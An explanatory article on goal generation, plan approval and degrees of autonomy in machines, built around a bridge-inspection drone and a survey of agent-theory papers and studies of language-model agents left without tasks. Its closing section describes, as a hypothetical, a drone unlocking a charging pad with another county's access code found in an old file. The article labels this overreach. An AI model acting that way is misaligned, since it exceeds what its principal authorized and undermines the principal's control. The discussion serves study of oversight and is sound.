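# Goal generation and plan approval in autonomous systems

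## What do goals, plans and approval mean when a machine acts?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person steering them at every step. Goal generation means that the system forms a goal no one explicitly ordered it to pursue. Plan approval means that someone outside the system must confirm a plan before the system carries it out. A self-driving car, a warehouse robot or an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to complete tasks) can have either feature without the other.

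The features correspond to the questions of who set the goal and who confirmed the plan. These questions now matter in practice because AI agents run for hours on a single request and take more steps in that time than a person could read and confirm. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide beforehand which goals it may take up and where it must stop and wait for approval.

### A drone at a bridge

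One small example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A county's roads department orders its drone to photograph every pier of the river bridge and return by four o'clock. The drone's software works out a route. Halfway through, the battery runs low, and the drone lands on a roadside pad to recharge. As it takes off again, its camera picks up smoke on the far bank. Nobody at the department mentioned smoke, but the software can recognise it and weigh a detour to inspect it against finishing the piers.

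The roads department is the drone's *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf a system acts and whose orders it should follow. The term comes from economics. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) applies the same model to machines: a user requests a task, and the system acts on its surroundings to perform it. The user can also be a machine. In Molina's example of a self-driving car, the passenger gives an autopilot a destination, and the autopilot then acts as the user of a lower-level controller, requesting certain trajectories and speeds. A drone has similar layers. A heading that the flight planner sends to the motor controller is an order if the system in question is the motor controller alone, but an internal detail if it is the whole drone. Who set a goal therefore depends on which parts count as the system.

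An *action* is a single step, such as climbing, turning or taking a picture. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, formalizes this using a set *S* of possible states of the world, a subset *G* of goal states, and a time limit τ. The system succeeds if its behaviour leads from a starting state into *G* before τ runs out. For a thermostat that controls an air conditioner, *G* contains every state in which the room is no warmer than the desired temperature. For the drone, *G* contains the states in which it is home with a usable picture of every pier, and τ is four o'clock. The notation doesn't specify who chose *G*, so the source of a goal has to be considered separately.

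A drone can have goals under the fairly modest condition that Castelfranchi (2011) sets in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*. A goal-directed agent must hold a representation of a state that may not exist yet, compare the world with it, and act when the two differ, otherwise doing nothing. He therefore excludes rain and cold, which have effects but contain no representation of an outcome, and devices that merely respond to a stimulus. A drone's list of piers still to photograph can serve as the representation, even if the drone doesn't want anything in the way a person does.

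An *order* is a goal or instruction that the principal gives to the system. Castelfranchi treats following an order as one case of adoption, in which one agent takes on a goal because it believes another agent has it, and keeps the goal only as long as the other agent does. So if the department cancels the inspection at noon, the drone's goal of photographing the piers should lapse at noon. If the drone kept photographing them, it would be pursuing a goal that began as an order but was no longer one.

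A *plan* is the set of actions a system intends to take towards a goal, including what it will do if circumstances change. The drone's plan covers its route, the sequence of piers and what to do if the battery runs low. How much of this the drone plans itself depends on the order. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes a task as a pair (α, *g*), where α is an action and *g* is the resulting state, and observes that a client can specify as much or as little of the pair as it likes. In closed delegation, the department would specify every waypoint and camera angle, and the drone would only carry them out. In open delegation, the department specifies a result and the drone chooses the actions. An order can also leave open whether to act at all. If the order is "Take close-ups if the concrete looks bad", the drone's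 software has to decide what counts as bad.

Principals leave so much open partly for convenience and partly because, as Falcone and Castelfranchi point out, they often lack the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full specification would need. Nobody in the county office knows how the wind is gusting under the bridge deck. An open order delegates the search for a plan, and sometimes the choice between alternatives, as well as the flying. Molina calls the distance between a request and the executable steps the abstraction gap. It is narrow for a thermostat, which needs only to compare two temperatures, and wide for a car whose passenger says "take me to the airport" and leaves the accelerating, braking and steering to the machine. The basic reason for asking to see the plan is that, when the gap is wide, the principal can tell rather little from the order about what the machine will do.

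Recharging is a *subgoal*, a goal the system adopts because reaching it helps to reach another goal. Castelfranchi attributes such goals to planning and problem-solving, and holds that a means derives its value from its end. Recharging passes a simple test for this, since without the inspection the drone would have no reason to land on the pad. No one at the department ordered the stop, but anyone who learned of it could trace it back to the inspection order in one step.

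The smoke fails that test. Take away the inspection, and whatever reason there was to look at the smoke is still there.

### Who set the goal?

If the drone turns towards the far bank, it is acting on a goal that is not in its orders and does not help it photograph the bridge. One explanation for such a goal, from Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003) in *Autonomy*, is that autonomous agents have motivations, which are standing preferences that give rise to goals.

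The detour can also be described more charitably, as a form of help. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several degrees of help, from doing literally what the client asked to what they call hyper-critical help. A hyper-critical helper adopts goals or interests of the client that the client had not considered, and in doing so neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves the delegated result. The smoke detour fits this description closely if it makes the drone miss some piers. A county presumably wants to know about a fire beside its bridge, so on this reading the drone is still working for its principal.

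That reading may well be right, but it doesn't change the answer, because who benefits from a goal is a separate question from who set it. The department may be delighted with a fire report it didn't order. It may also be annoyed. Falcone and Castelfranchi give two general reasons why a client might object to well-meant initiative. The initiative can damage the client's other goals, for instance because an engineer was waiting for the pictures. Or the helper may not be entitled to change the task, however good the result.

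### Who confirmed the plan?

Before take-off, the drone's software works out a route. The drone might then send the route to an engineer and stay on the ground until she accepts it, or it might take off at once. The order and the goal are the same in both cases, but only in the first has someone outside the drone approved how it will reach the goal.

Giving an order is therefore different from approving a plan. The department ordered the inspection before there was a plan to approve. Plan approval also differs from *action approval*, which requires someone outside the system to confirm a single step before the system takes it. An engineer who accepts the route confirms dozens of turns at once, along with the stop on the charging pad if the plan mentions it. Under action approval, the engineer would have to confirm each turn separately. A system that must wait for approval is usually called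 human-in-the-loop. If the drone instead acts unless a person watching stops it, the arrangement is usually called human-on-the-loop.

Checking the result afterwards is different from approving the plan, though everyday talk of "control" tends to confuse the two. Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" to mean finding out whether an action has succeeded. The client can do this itself, pass it to the contractor or a third party, or skip it. A department that looks through the drone's photographs the next morning has kept control in this sense, even if it never saw the route. It will find out if the drone missed a pier, but it will be too late to change a route that took the drone low over a school playground.

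Who set the goal and whether anyone approved the plan are also separate questions in the smoke case. The drone might form the goal of investigating and then ask the engineer before it turns, in which case it sets the goal itself and she confirms the plan. If it flies the ordered inspection on a route nobody looked at, it was given the goal but nobody approved the plan.

### Autonomous about what, and from whom?

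People tend to use the single word "autonomous" for all of this, which is too imprecise. Engineers often call a system autonomous without meaning that it has its own goals, even though the word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", as Omicini's *On Autonomy* notes. The paper quotes a US military roadmap for unmanned systems, in which an autonomous system chooses its behaviour to reach "a human-directed goal". It then gives a definition from agent theory, in which a goal-autonomous agent has goals of its own. The bridge drone could meet the first definition without ever meeting the second.

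Goodrich and colleagues collect more definitions, which also disagree. Under one, a robot can follow orders and still be autonomous, as long as the orders leave open exactly which steps are necessary. Under another, no one else may intervene in deciding how the agent should pursue its goals. A third divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control.

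The thermostat shows how far apart those last two can be. Goodrich and colleagues propose a measure they call fulfillment, which divides the courses of events in which a system succeeds by all the courses of events its algorithm can produce:

Fulfill = |SP| / |BP|

Here SP stands for success potential and BP for behaviour potential. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time scores 1, the maximum for self-sufficiency, because it reaches the desired temperature from every starting point without help. Yet it has almost nothing to decide, and somebody else chose the temperature, so the score doesn't measure whose goals a machine serves.

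Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, complain that even technical writers don't specify what they mean by "autonomy". They distinguish how a system does a task from what the task is. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the machine discovers how to do the task, but a programmer has already fixed what the task is.

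Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone offer the most useful correction in *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003), which defines autonomy as a relation between three things: "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y". Here *x* is the system, μ is the matter in question, and *y* is the other party. Castelfranchi's earlier paper, *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), also argued that autonomy is relational, and treated autonomy from the environment separately from autonomy from other agents.

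The claim that the drone is autonomous is incomplete until the blanks are filled in, and only then can somebody check it. The drone is autonomous about its route with respect to the roads department, but not with respect to air traffic controllers if they can close the airspace. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) also ties the relation to particular resources. For electricity, the drone depends on whoever runs the charging pad. Autonomy can depend on context as well. A drone that picks its own way in clear weather but needs a pilot in fog is autonomous about its route only in clear weather.

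Castelfranchi and Falcone use the relation to separate three kinds of autonomy. With *executive autonomy*, a system decides how to reach a goal that someone else supplies. With *goal autonomy*, it can set goals on its own. With *social autonomy*, it can pursue its goals without other agents. The terms vary a little between papers. In their 1999 paper, "executive autonomy" meant only carrying out a completely specified plan, and free choice of means was called "planning autonomy". This section uses the 2003 sense of "executive autonomy", given above.

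The drone can have executive autonomy without goal autonomy. Suppose its software picks routes, reorders the piers when the wind changes and decides when to recharge, but has no routine for taking up anything outside the order. If smoke drifts into the frame, the software treats it only as a flaw in the photograph, and the drone flies on to the next pier. It has wide freedom over means but none over ends. The reverse is possible but less common. A drone might pick its own subjects to photograph but be able to fly only along routes an operator has drawn. Social autonomy varies independently of both. If a technician has to plug in the charging cable, the drone lacks social autonomy for that task, even if it chose its route freely.

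Now suppose that the manufacturer programmed every drone it sells to investigate any smoke its camera detects. The department never ordered this and may not know about it. Molina would count goals that a developer has permanently built in among "the system's own goals", and gives the example of a car that refuses a passenger's request to ignore traffic laws. Castelfranchi treats goals that designers build in as given, and groups them with goals that someone imposes from outside. The disagreement mostly goes away once we specify with respect to whom the drone is autonomous. When it investigates smoke, it is autonomous with respect to the department but not the manufacturer.

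Approval fits into the same relation, though it is not one of the three kinds. A drone can be fully autonomous with respect to the engineer in choosing which route to propose and still depend on her approval to fly it.

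## When does a system set its own goals?

When the bridge drone turned towards the smoke, it took up a goal that its order didn't contain. One possible source of such a goal is motivation. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) turns this explanation into a set of definitions. They are simple enough to apply to a coffee cup, and they distinguish a machine that has a goal from one that generates its own.

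### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno define an *object* as anything with a set of attributes (perceivable features) and a set of actions it can perform. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, and an *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation. In the paper's formal notation, these two conditions are goals ≠ { } and motivations ≠ { }, where { } is the empty set.

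For Luck and d'Inverno, a china cup that nobody is using is an object. Once someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. If someone turns it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes an agent for keeping the papers in place. They claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one inside it. They imagine a café waiter looking at a half-full cup of lemon tea. If he thinks the customer still wants it, he sees an agent storing her tea and leaves it alone. Otherwise he sees an object and clears it away.

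Luck and d'Inverno's definition is much broader than Castelfranchi's, which excludes a cup because it requires a goal-directed agent to represent the state it is after. But the broader definition lets them trace a goal from the person who has it to whatever serves it, whether that is a colleague, a robot or a cup.

Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot can be an object, an agent or an autonomous agent. Without power it is an object, useful for little more than propping things up. With power and a goal, such as riveting a panel to a hull, it is an agent. It becomes autonomous once it has motivations, and Luck and d'Inverno give it three: achievement (fitting tyres to cars on a production line), hunger (maintaining its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals to attach tyres. If its power runs low, it may replace the tyre goal with a goal to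 recharge, and if it has worked so long that it might overheat, it can generate a goal to pause.

The bridge drone recharged as a subgoal of its inspection, but the robot recharges because of its hunger drive and would do so even if there were no cars on the line. An observer couldn't tell the difference by watching both machines plug themselves in.

Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a state of affairs. Luck and d'Inverno's example is greed. No state of the world counts as achieving greed, but greed may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, which a person could achieve. Motivations are also non-derivative, meaning an agent doesn't have them for the sake of a further goal.

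The argument for including motivations is that goals must originate somewhere. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker. A robot without motivations may get its goal from a foreman, who got it from the plant manager, who got it from someone else. If every agent adopted its goals from another agent, this chain would never end. Some agent must therefore generate goals, and Luck and d'Inverno call that agent autonomous.

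At most, the argument shows that some agent in the chain generated the goal, and that agent could be a person, such as the coffee drinker or the plant manager, rather than a machine. The chain could also end at an agent that neither adopted its goal from another agent nor generated it, but has always had it because of evolution or a manufacturing accident. The regress still gives us a way to find out who set a goal, by tracing it back until there is no earlier order.

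*A Formal Framework* doesn't explain how a motivation produces a goal. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), Luck and d'Inverno propose a mechanism. The agent has a stored repository of known goals, and a function that gives a score to any set of those goals, depending on the agent's motivations *M* and the goals *G* it already has. The agent looks for a set *g* that scores at least as well as every other set *h* in the repository:

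effect(*M*, *G*, *g*) ≥ effect(*M*, *G*, *h*)

An autonomous agent chooses a goal based on its motivations and adds it to its current goals. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, gives each motivation a strength, which can be fixed or can vary with circumstances. Hunger, for example, grows the longer an agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats. The agent might act on a motivation only once it passes a threshold, or it might act on whichever motivation is strongest. So two robots with the same motivations, the same repository of goals and the same car in front of them can choose different goals because one's battery is full and the other's is nearly flat.

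Someone had already written every goal in this scheme into the repository, though, so the robot generates a goal only in the sense that it takes one up without an order.

Luck and d'Inverno insist that autonomy "either exists or it does not". This follows from their definitions, because a set of motivations is either empty or it isn't. Independence comes in degrees. *Autonomy* describes Barber and Martin's proposal to measure autonomy by an agent's influence over a decision. Under this measure, an agent has full autonomy if it decides alone, less the more partners it shares the decision with, and none if it only takes commands. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe regard this as a useful measure of independence, but not of autonomy. A robot that needs a technician to unlock the charger is less independent than one that can plug itself in, but both generated the goal of recharging. An autonomous agent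 can even generate the goal of being supervised, as people do when they defer to an expert.

*Autonomy* rightly separates needing help with a goal from having set it. Its all-or-nothing claim is weaker, and the paper partly concedes this by setting aside "degrees of goal generation" in a parenthesis. Under that claim, a machine with one motivation and two stored goals is in the same class as a human being. A factory owner would learn from the label that the robot will sometimes act on goals nobody ordered, but not how often it will do so or how surprising those goals might be.

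### What if a designer installed the motivations?

The robot's hunger is code that somebody wrote, and presumably the same person wrote the repository of goals and the rule for choosing among them. One could therefore say that the recharging goal belongs to the designer, who set it in advance.

Luck and d'Inverno's own remarks lend this objection some support. They class ordinary programs as agents but not autonomous agents, since the programs lack motivations and their programmers decide what they are for. In another short paper, also titled *Autonomy*, they report the AI researcher Luc Steels's view that most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they are under their designers' control.

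*Autonomy* accepts that designers install motivations, and treats this as a form of control. If autonomy means generating one's own goals, then by definition nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but a designer can choose motivations that guide and constrain it from within. The paper also warns that goal-generating systems could be very dangerous in control of tanks or missiles.

The objection may also rule out people. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer set for it, where the designer may be a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. People didn't choose to feel hunger. If an installed motivation disqualifies the robot, an inherited one seems to disqualify the person too, and then nobody generates goals and the regress of goal-setters never ends. Botelho,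 Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, reply similarly to the claim that only living things have their own motives because only they need to survive. They argue that a bacterium is also a rule-following system, whose behaviour depends on its state and the natural forces acting on it. This removes one reason for excluding machines, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has motives.

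Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent to have more than installed goals. It must also be able to develop new goals from what it experiences while pursuing the old ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try cracking every other object it finds. An octopus that has learned to hunt alongside certain fish may start looking for those fish before it hunts. The factory robot does not meet this requirement, because even ten years on the production line would not change its repository.

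The designer objection defeats the claim that the robot is the ultimate source of its goals, but not the weaker claim that it formed this goal that afternoon without an order from anyone at the plant. As with the drone's built-in interest in smoke, the robot is autonomous about recharging with respect to the plant but not with respect to its designer. The plant manager still needs to know that the robot may leave the line to recharge.

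### Who can take the goal away?

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) makes a system's autonomy depend on whether anyone keeps authority over it, regardless of where its goals came from. This is a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, and it reports no experiments. Ferreira separates three things that people often conflate when they call a machine autonomous: the origin of its goals, ownership (who keeps it running and can shut it down), and retained authority. Retained authority exists when a principal holds a *mandate* over the machine, which is a record of what the machine may do on the principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate by authorizing the machine and can revoke it.

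An agent is autonomous if it has no mandate and delegated if it has one. A self-driving car is delegated, however well it drives, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A delegated agent can also start tasks without being asked. In one of Ferreira's examples, a personal assistant overhears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday. It sets aside time in the calendar and drafts an outline, but leaves the sending to the user. The assistant is still delegated, because it acts under a standing mandate that the user can withdraw.

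Ferreira treats whether something is an agent as a separate question. An agent needs standing commitments, perception of its situation, some appraisal of what matters, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A machine that lacks any of these is only a system, though it can still be a delegated system if someone holds a mandate over it.

Luck and d'Inverno count a thermostat as an agent because it serves a goal, but not as an autonomous one, because it has no motivations. Ferreira agrees that it isn't autonomous but doesn't consider it an agent either, because its threshold is fixed and it appraises nothing. Ferreira calls it a delegated system, because the person who turns the dial gives it a minimal mandate.

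Luck and d'Inverno call the factory robot autonomous because its goals arise from its motivations. On Ferreira's account, the robot is instead delegated if the foreman gave it its work and can cancel the recharging and send it back to the tyres. The plant then holds a mandate, whatever motivations the robot's designer installed.

Suppose a marine laboratory builds a float whose only goal is to count whales, gives up any right to redirect it, removes its radio and drops it in the ocean. Ferreira holds that an agent is autonomous from its first step if its builder retains no authority over it, so the float is autonomous if it meets the conditions for being an agent. Luck and d'Inverno would call it only an agent, because it has no motivations and will never form another goal. If the laboratory had given it a motivation such as curiosity, they would have called it autonomous even while it was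 still in the workshop.

The two accounts give opposite verdicts on the robot and the float, most likely because they answer different questions. Luck and d'Inverno ask where goals come from, while Ferreira asks who may change them. Luck and d'Inverno's test is better for deciding who set the goal. The float generates no goals, and when the laboratory walks away, the laboratory's position changes but the way the float works does not. Ferreira's test matters once a machine has taken up a goal that its principal dislikes, because a foreman who can call the robot back is much better off than one who can't, even if the two robots have identical motivations.

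An organization can also have authority that it cannot exercise. Suppose the laboratory kept the radio and its right to redirect the float, and then a storm broke the antenna. The laboratory would still be entitled to change the goal but would be unable to do so. Ferreira requires a mandate to be "operative", and in a case like this it is important to say whether that word refers to a right or a working channel.

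### How does a surprise become a goal?

Luck and d'Inverno's repository accounts for which goal the system chooses, but not for what makes it look for a new goal at that moment. In a design called *goal-driven autonomy*, the system looks for a new goal when it observes something it didn't expect. The planner produces a plan and a list of what the system should observe while carrying out the plan. The system then repeats four steps for as long as it runs.

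The first step is to detect a discrepancy. As the bridge drone leaves the charging pad, its plan predicts that the next pier will appear against a clear bank, but the camera shows a dark, spreading patch over the trees. The software compares the two and records the difference.

Next, the software generates hypotheses about what caused the difference. The patch could be smoke from a brush fire, smoke from someone burning garden waste, fog, or dirt on the lens. The software can use earlier observations to choose between these hypotheses. For instance, if the patch stays in the same corner of the frame as the drone turns, dirt on the lens becomes more likely.

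In the third step, the system uses the explanation to form candidate goals that were not in its order. A brush fire might lead it to consider inspecting the far bank or alerting the roads department, while a dirty lens might lead it to consider retaking the last few photographs.

Finally, the software chooses among the new candidate goals and the unfinished inspection. It can add, drop or change goals before passing the result to the planner. The drone may finish the piers first, detour and come back, or abandon the inspection. In each case, the planner makes a new plan with new expectations, and the comparison starts again.

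An early program of this kind, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), handled surprises better than a system that could revise its plans but not its goals. However, engineers had to write the rules that determined which goals ARTUE formed, and a rule such as "if there is smoke, inspect it" works only for situations that an engineer foresaw. A later version, M-ARTUE, replaced those rules with three general motivations. The social motivation favours goals that operators have given, the opportunity motivation favours saving resources and keeping options open, and the exploration motivation favours states the system hasn't visited.

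M-ARTUE gives each motivation *m* an urgency *u*, which depends on the current state *s*, and a fitness *f*, which measures how well the states *X* that the system expects to pass through on the way to a goal would serve that motivation. The score of a goal is the sum over the motivations:

score(*goal*) = Σ *u*ₘ(*s*) × *f*ₘ(*X*)

The urgency of the social motivation rises the longer the system goes without achieving an operator's goal. The urgency of exploration starts high and falls. Suppose a drone with this software can either finish the piers or inspect the smoke. Finishing the piers has a fitness of 1.0 for social, 0.5 for opportunity and 0.1 for exploration. Inspecting the smoke has fitnesses of 0, 0.3 and 0.9, in the same order. Just after take-off, the urgencies of the three motivations might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Much later in the flight, if the drone still hasn't achieved an operator's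 goal, they might be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Goal | Score just after take-off | Score late in the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the piers | 0.29 | 1.12 |
| Inspect the smoke | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The drone investigates the smoke in the first case and ignores it in the second, though the smoke is the same. The calculation doesn't represent the danger of fire. The early drone investigates because the far bank is new to it, and it would just as readily investigate an unfamiliar car park. In a simulation of Mars rovers, M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE without needing ARTUE's hand-written rules, so general motivations can save a lot of engineering work. They also make it harder for a principal to predict from the order what the machine will investigate.

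Designers accept that drawback mainly where asking a person is slow or impossible. An underwater vehicle, for example, can't consult its operators without surfacing. But the first of the four steps depends on the quality of the sensors and software that feed it. In tests on one underwater vehicle, the low-level control software miscalculated the vehicle's motion, and the vehicle strayed far from its course. The control software never reported the problem, so the part of the system that forms goals had no discrepancy to explain.

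### Choosing what to practise

Goal-driven autonomy works by comparing events with what a plan predicted, and the plan usually comes from an order. Other systems, called *autotelic* agents, choose goals without an order. The name comes from the Greek for "self" and "end", and researchers build these agents to practise skills before anyone needs those skills.

The difficulty is deciding what to practise. A robot arm that picks goals at random will waste time on things it can already do and on things it can't possibly do. A common solution is to choose by *learning progress*, which is the change in the success rate on a goal between an earlier batch of attempts and a recent one:

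progress(*goal*) = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

Suppose the arm has three goals. Its success rate has risen from 0.95 to 0.96 at pushing a ball and from 0.30 to 0.55 at stacking two blocks, and has stayed at 0 at opening a locked drawer. Progress is then 0.01, 0.25 and 0, so the arm practises stacking. As it masters stacking, its success rate levels off, progress falls towards zero, and the arm switches to another goal. It works through a sort of curriculum that nobody wrote. The formula uses the absolute value so that a drop in success also counts. If success at pushing the ball fell from 0.95 to 0.70, progress would be 0.25, and the arm would go back to practising it.

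An arm that followed this rule strictly would never try the drawer again, even after it had learned to use a key. Designers therefore usually have the system choose some goals at random. For example, the arm could pick a goal at random in 20% of its attempts and in proportion to progress in the other 80%. It would then spend about 84% of its attempts on stacking, 10% on the ball and 7% on the drawer. However, if the arm has a constant 50% chance of success at some goal, its success rates in two batches of 20 attempts will typically differ by about 0.16 through luck alone, and the arm will count this as progress. Larger batches reduce the problem, but they make the arm slower to detect real improvement.

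With learning progress, the programmer usually fixes a range of possible tasks, and the machine decides which to work on. In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, the range of tasks is the repository and the preference for progress is the motivation. Like greed, this motivation has no end state that would fulfil it. The designer objection also applies, since somebody chose the formula. But the stacking goal depends on the arm's own record of successes and failures, and an identical arm with a different record would choose differently. The arm therefore comes a little closer than the factory robot to what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask for.

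### What do language models do without a task?

A language model's dispositions come from training on text and from later training to follow instructions, not from a programmed repository of goals or a formula for curiosity. So it isn't obvious what an agent built on a language model will do without instructions.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested how six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google behave when told, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became part of its input for the next. The agent had a memory that lasted across cycles and a tool for messaging an operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside this setup.

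In seven runs, the agents set up projects and worked through them. In four, they ran something like experiments on themselves, and in seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only xAI's Grok 4 produced all three patterns.

One o3 run shows how far a project could go. The agent started with ant colonies, then moved on to ant-inspired algorithms that find good routes by laying down simulated pheromone. It proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to repel the simulated ants from bad routes, wrote pseudocode, and analysed a toy case with two paths. It then wrote a program it had no means of running and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In a run from the self-experiment group, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the ninth cycle by messaging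 the operator. It read its own notes instead and recorded the prediction as false.

No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had only ten cycles, a notebook and a message tool, so they had little opportunity to do anything worrying.

The o3 agent did generate a goal. Nobody asked for an ant algorithm, and the goal organized several cycles of work. It is less clear whether anything like a standing motivation lay behind it. Szeider (2026) claims in a set of lecture slides, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, that whatever emerges in this set-up comes from the model. That is too strong, because the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The agent began by adopting the objective of building a knowledge base "through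 continuous exploration", which repeats the prompt almost word for word. The agent chose ants itself, but it seems to have explored because it was instructed to.

The operator also had some influence. In the Gemini run, the operator told the agent that it was there to explore without guidance, and in one of the Opus runs the agent changed direction after the operator questioned a line of reasoning. The agreement between runs of the same model is also less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0.2 or lower for every model. Low temperature can't fully explain the agreement, however, because Grok 4 ran at zero and still varied the most.

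Later studies suggest that the instructions and surroundings matter a lot. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent whose loop includes a step for setting its own task. The agent could propose and solve tasks, but it was sensitive to the wording of its prompt and tended to give itself the same tasks again. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a shared simulated world, varies the wording as part of the experiment. Some agents receive no motivational text, some are encouraged to create, and some are told that they have "no set goal". Even that last message suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting, which illustrates how hard it is to tell a language model that it is free to choose its goals without also suggesting some.

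In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a coding assistant in control of a body on a virtual island, with a minimal instruction that named no task or reward. The assistant began to move the body, and similar activities recurred across thirteen agents even though their histories diverged. The researchers ask whether this counts as play, which people do for its own sake. If it does, it would be a better example of a self-set goal than the o3 project, because the instruction didn't mention any activity.

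Other researchers have had trouble getting agents to act on their own initiative. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) lived in an open online world and talked to people and one another on Discord, a chat service. At first they did almost nothing except react, and self-initiated activity stayed low even as more agents joined. In response, the researchers removed instructions that discouraged autonomy, gave each agent a basic income of $15 a day and reworked the information it received. *OpenLife* attributes the low activity partly to weak mechanisms for sustained self-directed work and partly to a world in which agents had almost no way to earn money.

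*Read and Ignore* (2026), the largest body of evidence, supports the same conclusion. It covers 93,594 turns by agents in simulated public service settings, where the files describe realistic problems and the prompt leaves the task open. Agents read the files in 96.9% of open-ended runs, but 80.3% of all open-ended runs were idle, and only 18.7% produced an artifact or a self-chosen task. When agents received an explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced something. The agents without a task often saw what they could do. Across nine of the ten models, they named at least one lever for a decision in 72% of open-ended runs and worked on one in 4.3%.

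That gap is strong evidence against the idea that these models have a general drive to set goals. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent that notices a problem generates a candidate goal, which then competes with others. These agents noticed problems but mostly stopped there. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs in these settings, the agent said it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a sandbox with no context. Szeider's agents, too, had almost no context, so their activity may be weak evidence of what an agent would do in an office full of files.

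Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and does not claim that the agents are self-aware. Training would explain why GPT-5 and o3, which developers tuned to complete tasks, invented tasks. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore environments without a task and found that reinforcement learning on tasks can make agents worse at exploring freely. What a model does without a task therefore depends at least partly on how it was trained.

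Behavior that comes from a trained habit could still count as goal generation, because the habit could be a motivation in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, just as code for hunger could be. To qualify, the habit would have to work as a standing preference that produces suitable goals in different situations and under differently worded prompts. The evidence so far shows only that agents can form a goal and pursue it for several cycles if a prompt invites them to, and that they often wait for instructions if the setting looks like someone else's workplace. The models Szeider tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

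Developers can program the conditions under which an agent starts work by itself. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) begins an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It then picks its own tasks, using built-in routines for inspecting the system and improving itself, under a policy that rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes. As with the factory robot, though, someone has decided in advance what kinds of goals it will find.

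## What goals does a system add while carrying out an order?

An agent carrying out an order has to decide things the order left open, and some of those decisions amount to new goals. Agents without a task, by contrast, mostly wait for one.

A longer order doesn't solve this. Suppose the roads department lists every waypoint, camera angle and charging stop for its bridge drone. The list still doesn't cover a second drone parked on the charging pad, or an angler on the bank who waves the drone away. The department can add a rule for each case, but the rules will need exceptions too, and eventually two of them will conflict. "Photograph every pier" and "return by four" already conflict on a windy day, and nothing in the order determines which takes priority.

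### Method and purpose

Closed delegation specifies the method, as in an order to fly fourteen waypoints at a height of twelve metres and take one picture at each. Open delegation specifies less, sometimes only the purpose, as in an order to find out whether the bridge can reopen on Monday.

In US military doctrine, the *commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. It is meant to let subordinates act sensibly when the plan breaks down and no new orders arrive. Suppose a company is ordered to hold a hill to keep the enemy from reaching a bridge, but the enemy heads for a ford downstream. The company will move to the ford only if it knows why it was ordered to hold the hill.

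If fog covers the river, a drone given only the waypoints will comply with its order by bringing back fourteen pictures of fog. A drone given the purpose could wait, fly closer, or report that pictures are useless today. But it could also conclude that it needs last year's photographs, the traffic records or a look behind a locked inspection hatch. Intent works among soldiers partly because they share training and law with their commanders, which rule out most of the bad ways to guard a ford without anyone having to mention them. Their orders also usually include limits, such as a boundary the company may not cross. A principal who gives a machine only a purpose can't assume that it has the same training, law or limits.

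### When does filling the gap become goal generation?

Asking whether a goal would lose its point without the order identifies subgoals such as recharging, but the test is too broad. Suppose someone has locked the charging pad, and the drone's software unlocks it with a neighbouring county's access code that it found in an old maintenance file. The drone would have no reason to unlock the pad without the inspection, so unlocking it is a subgoal, but nobody at the roads department would say they had ordered it.

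A better test is whether the principal, if asked beforehand, would have recognized the subgoal as part of the order. If so, the drone is only working out the details of the order; otherwise, it has generated a goal, even though it did so to carry out the order. The department would say yes to recharging, but it would say no, or at least "call us first", to using the other county's code. Using the code is *overreach*, action that serves the ordered goal but goes beyond what the principal authorized. The smoke detour isn't overreach because it doesn't serve the inspection.

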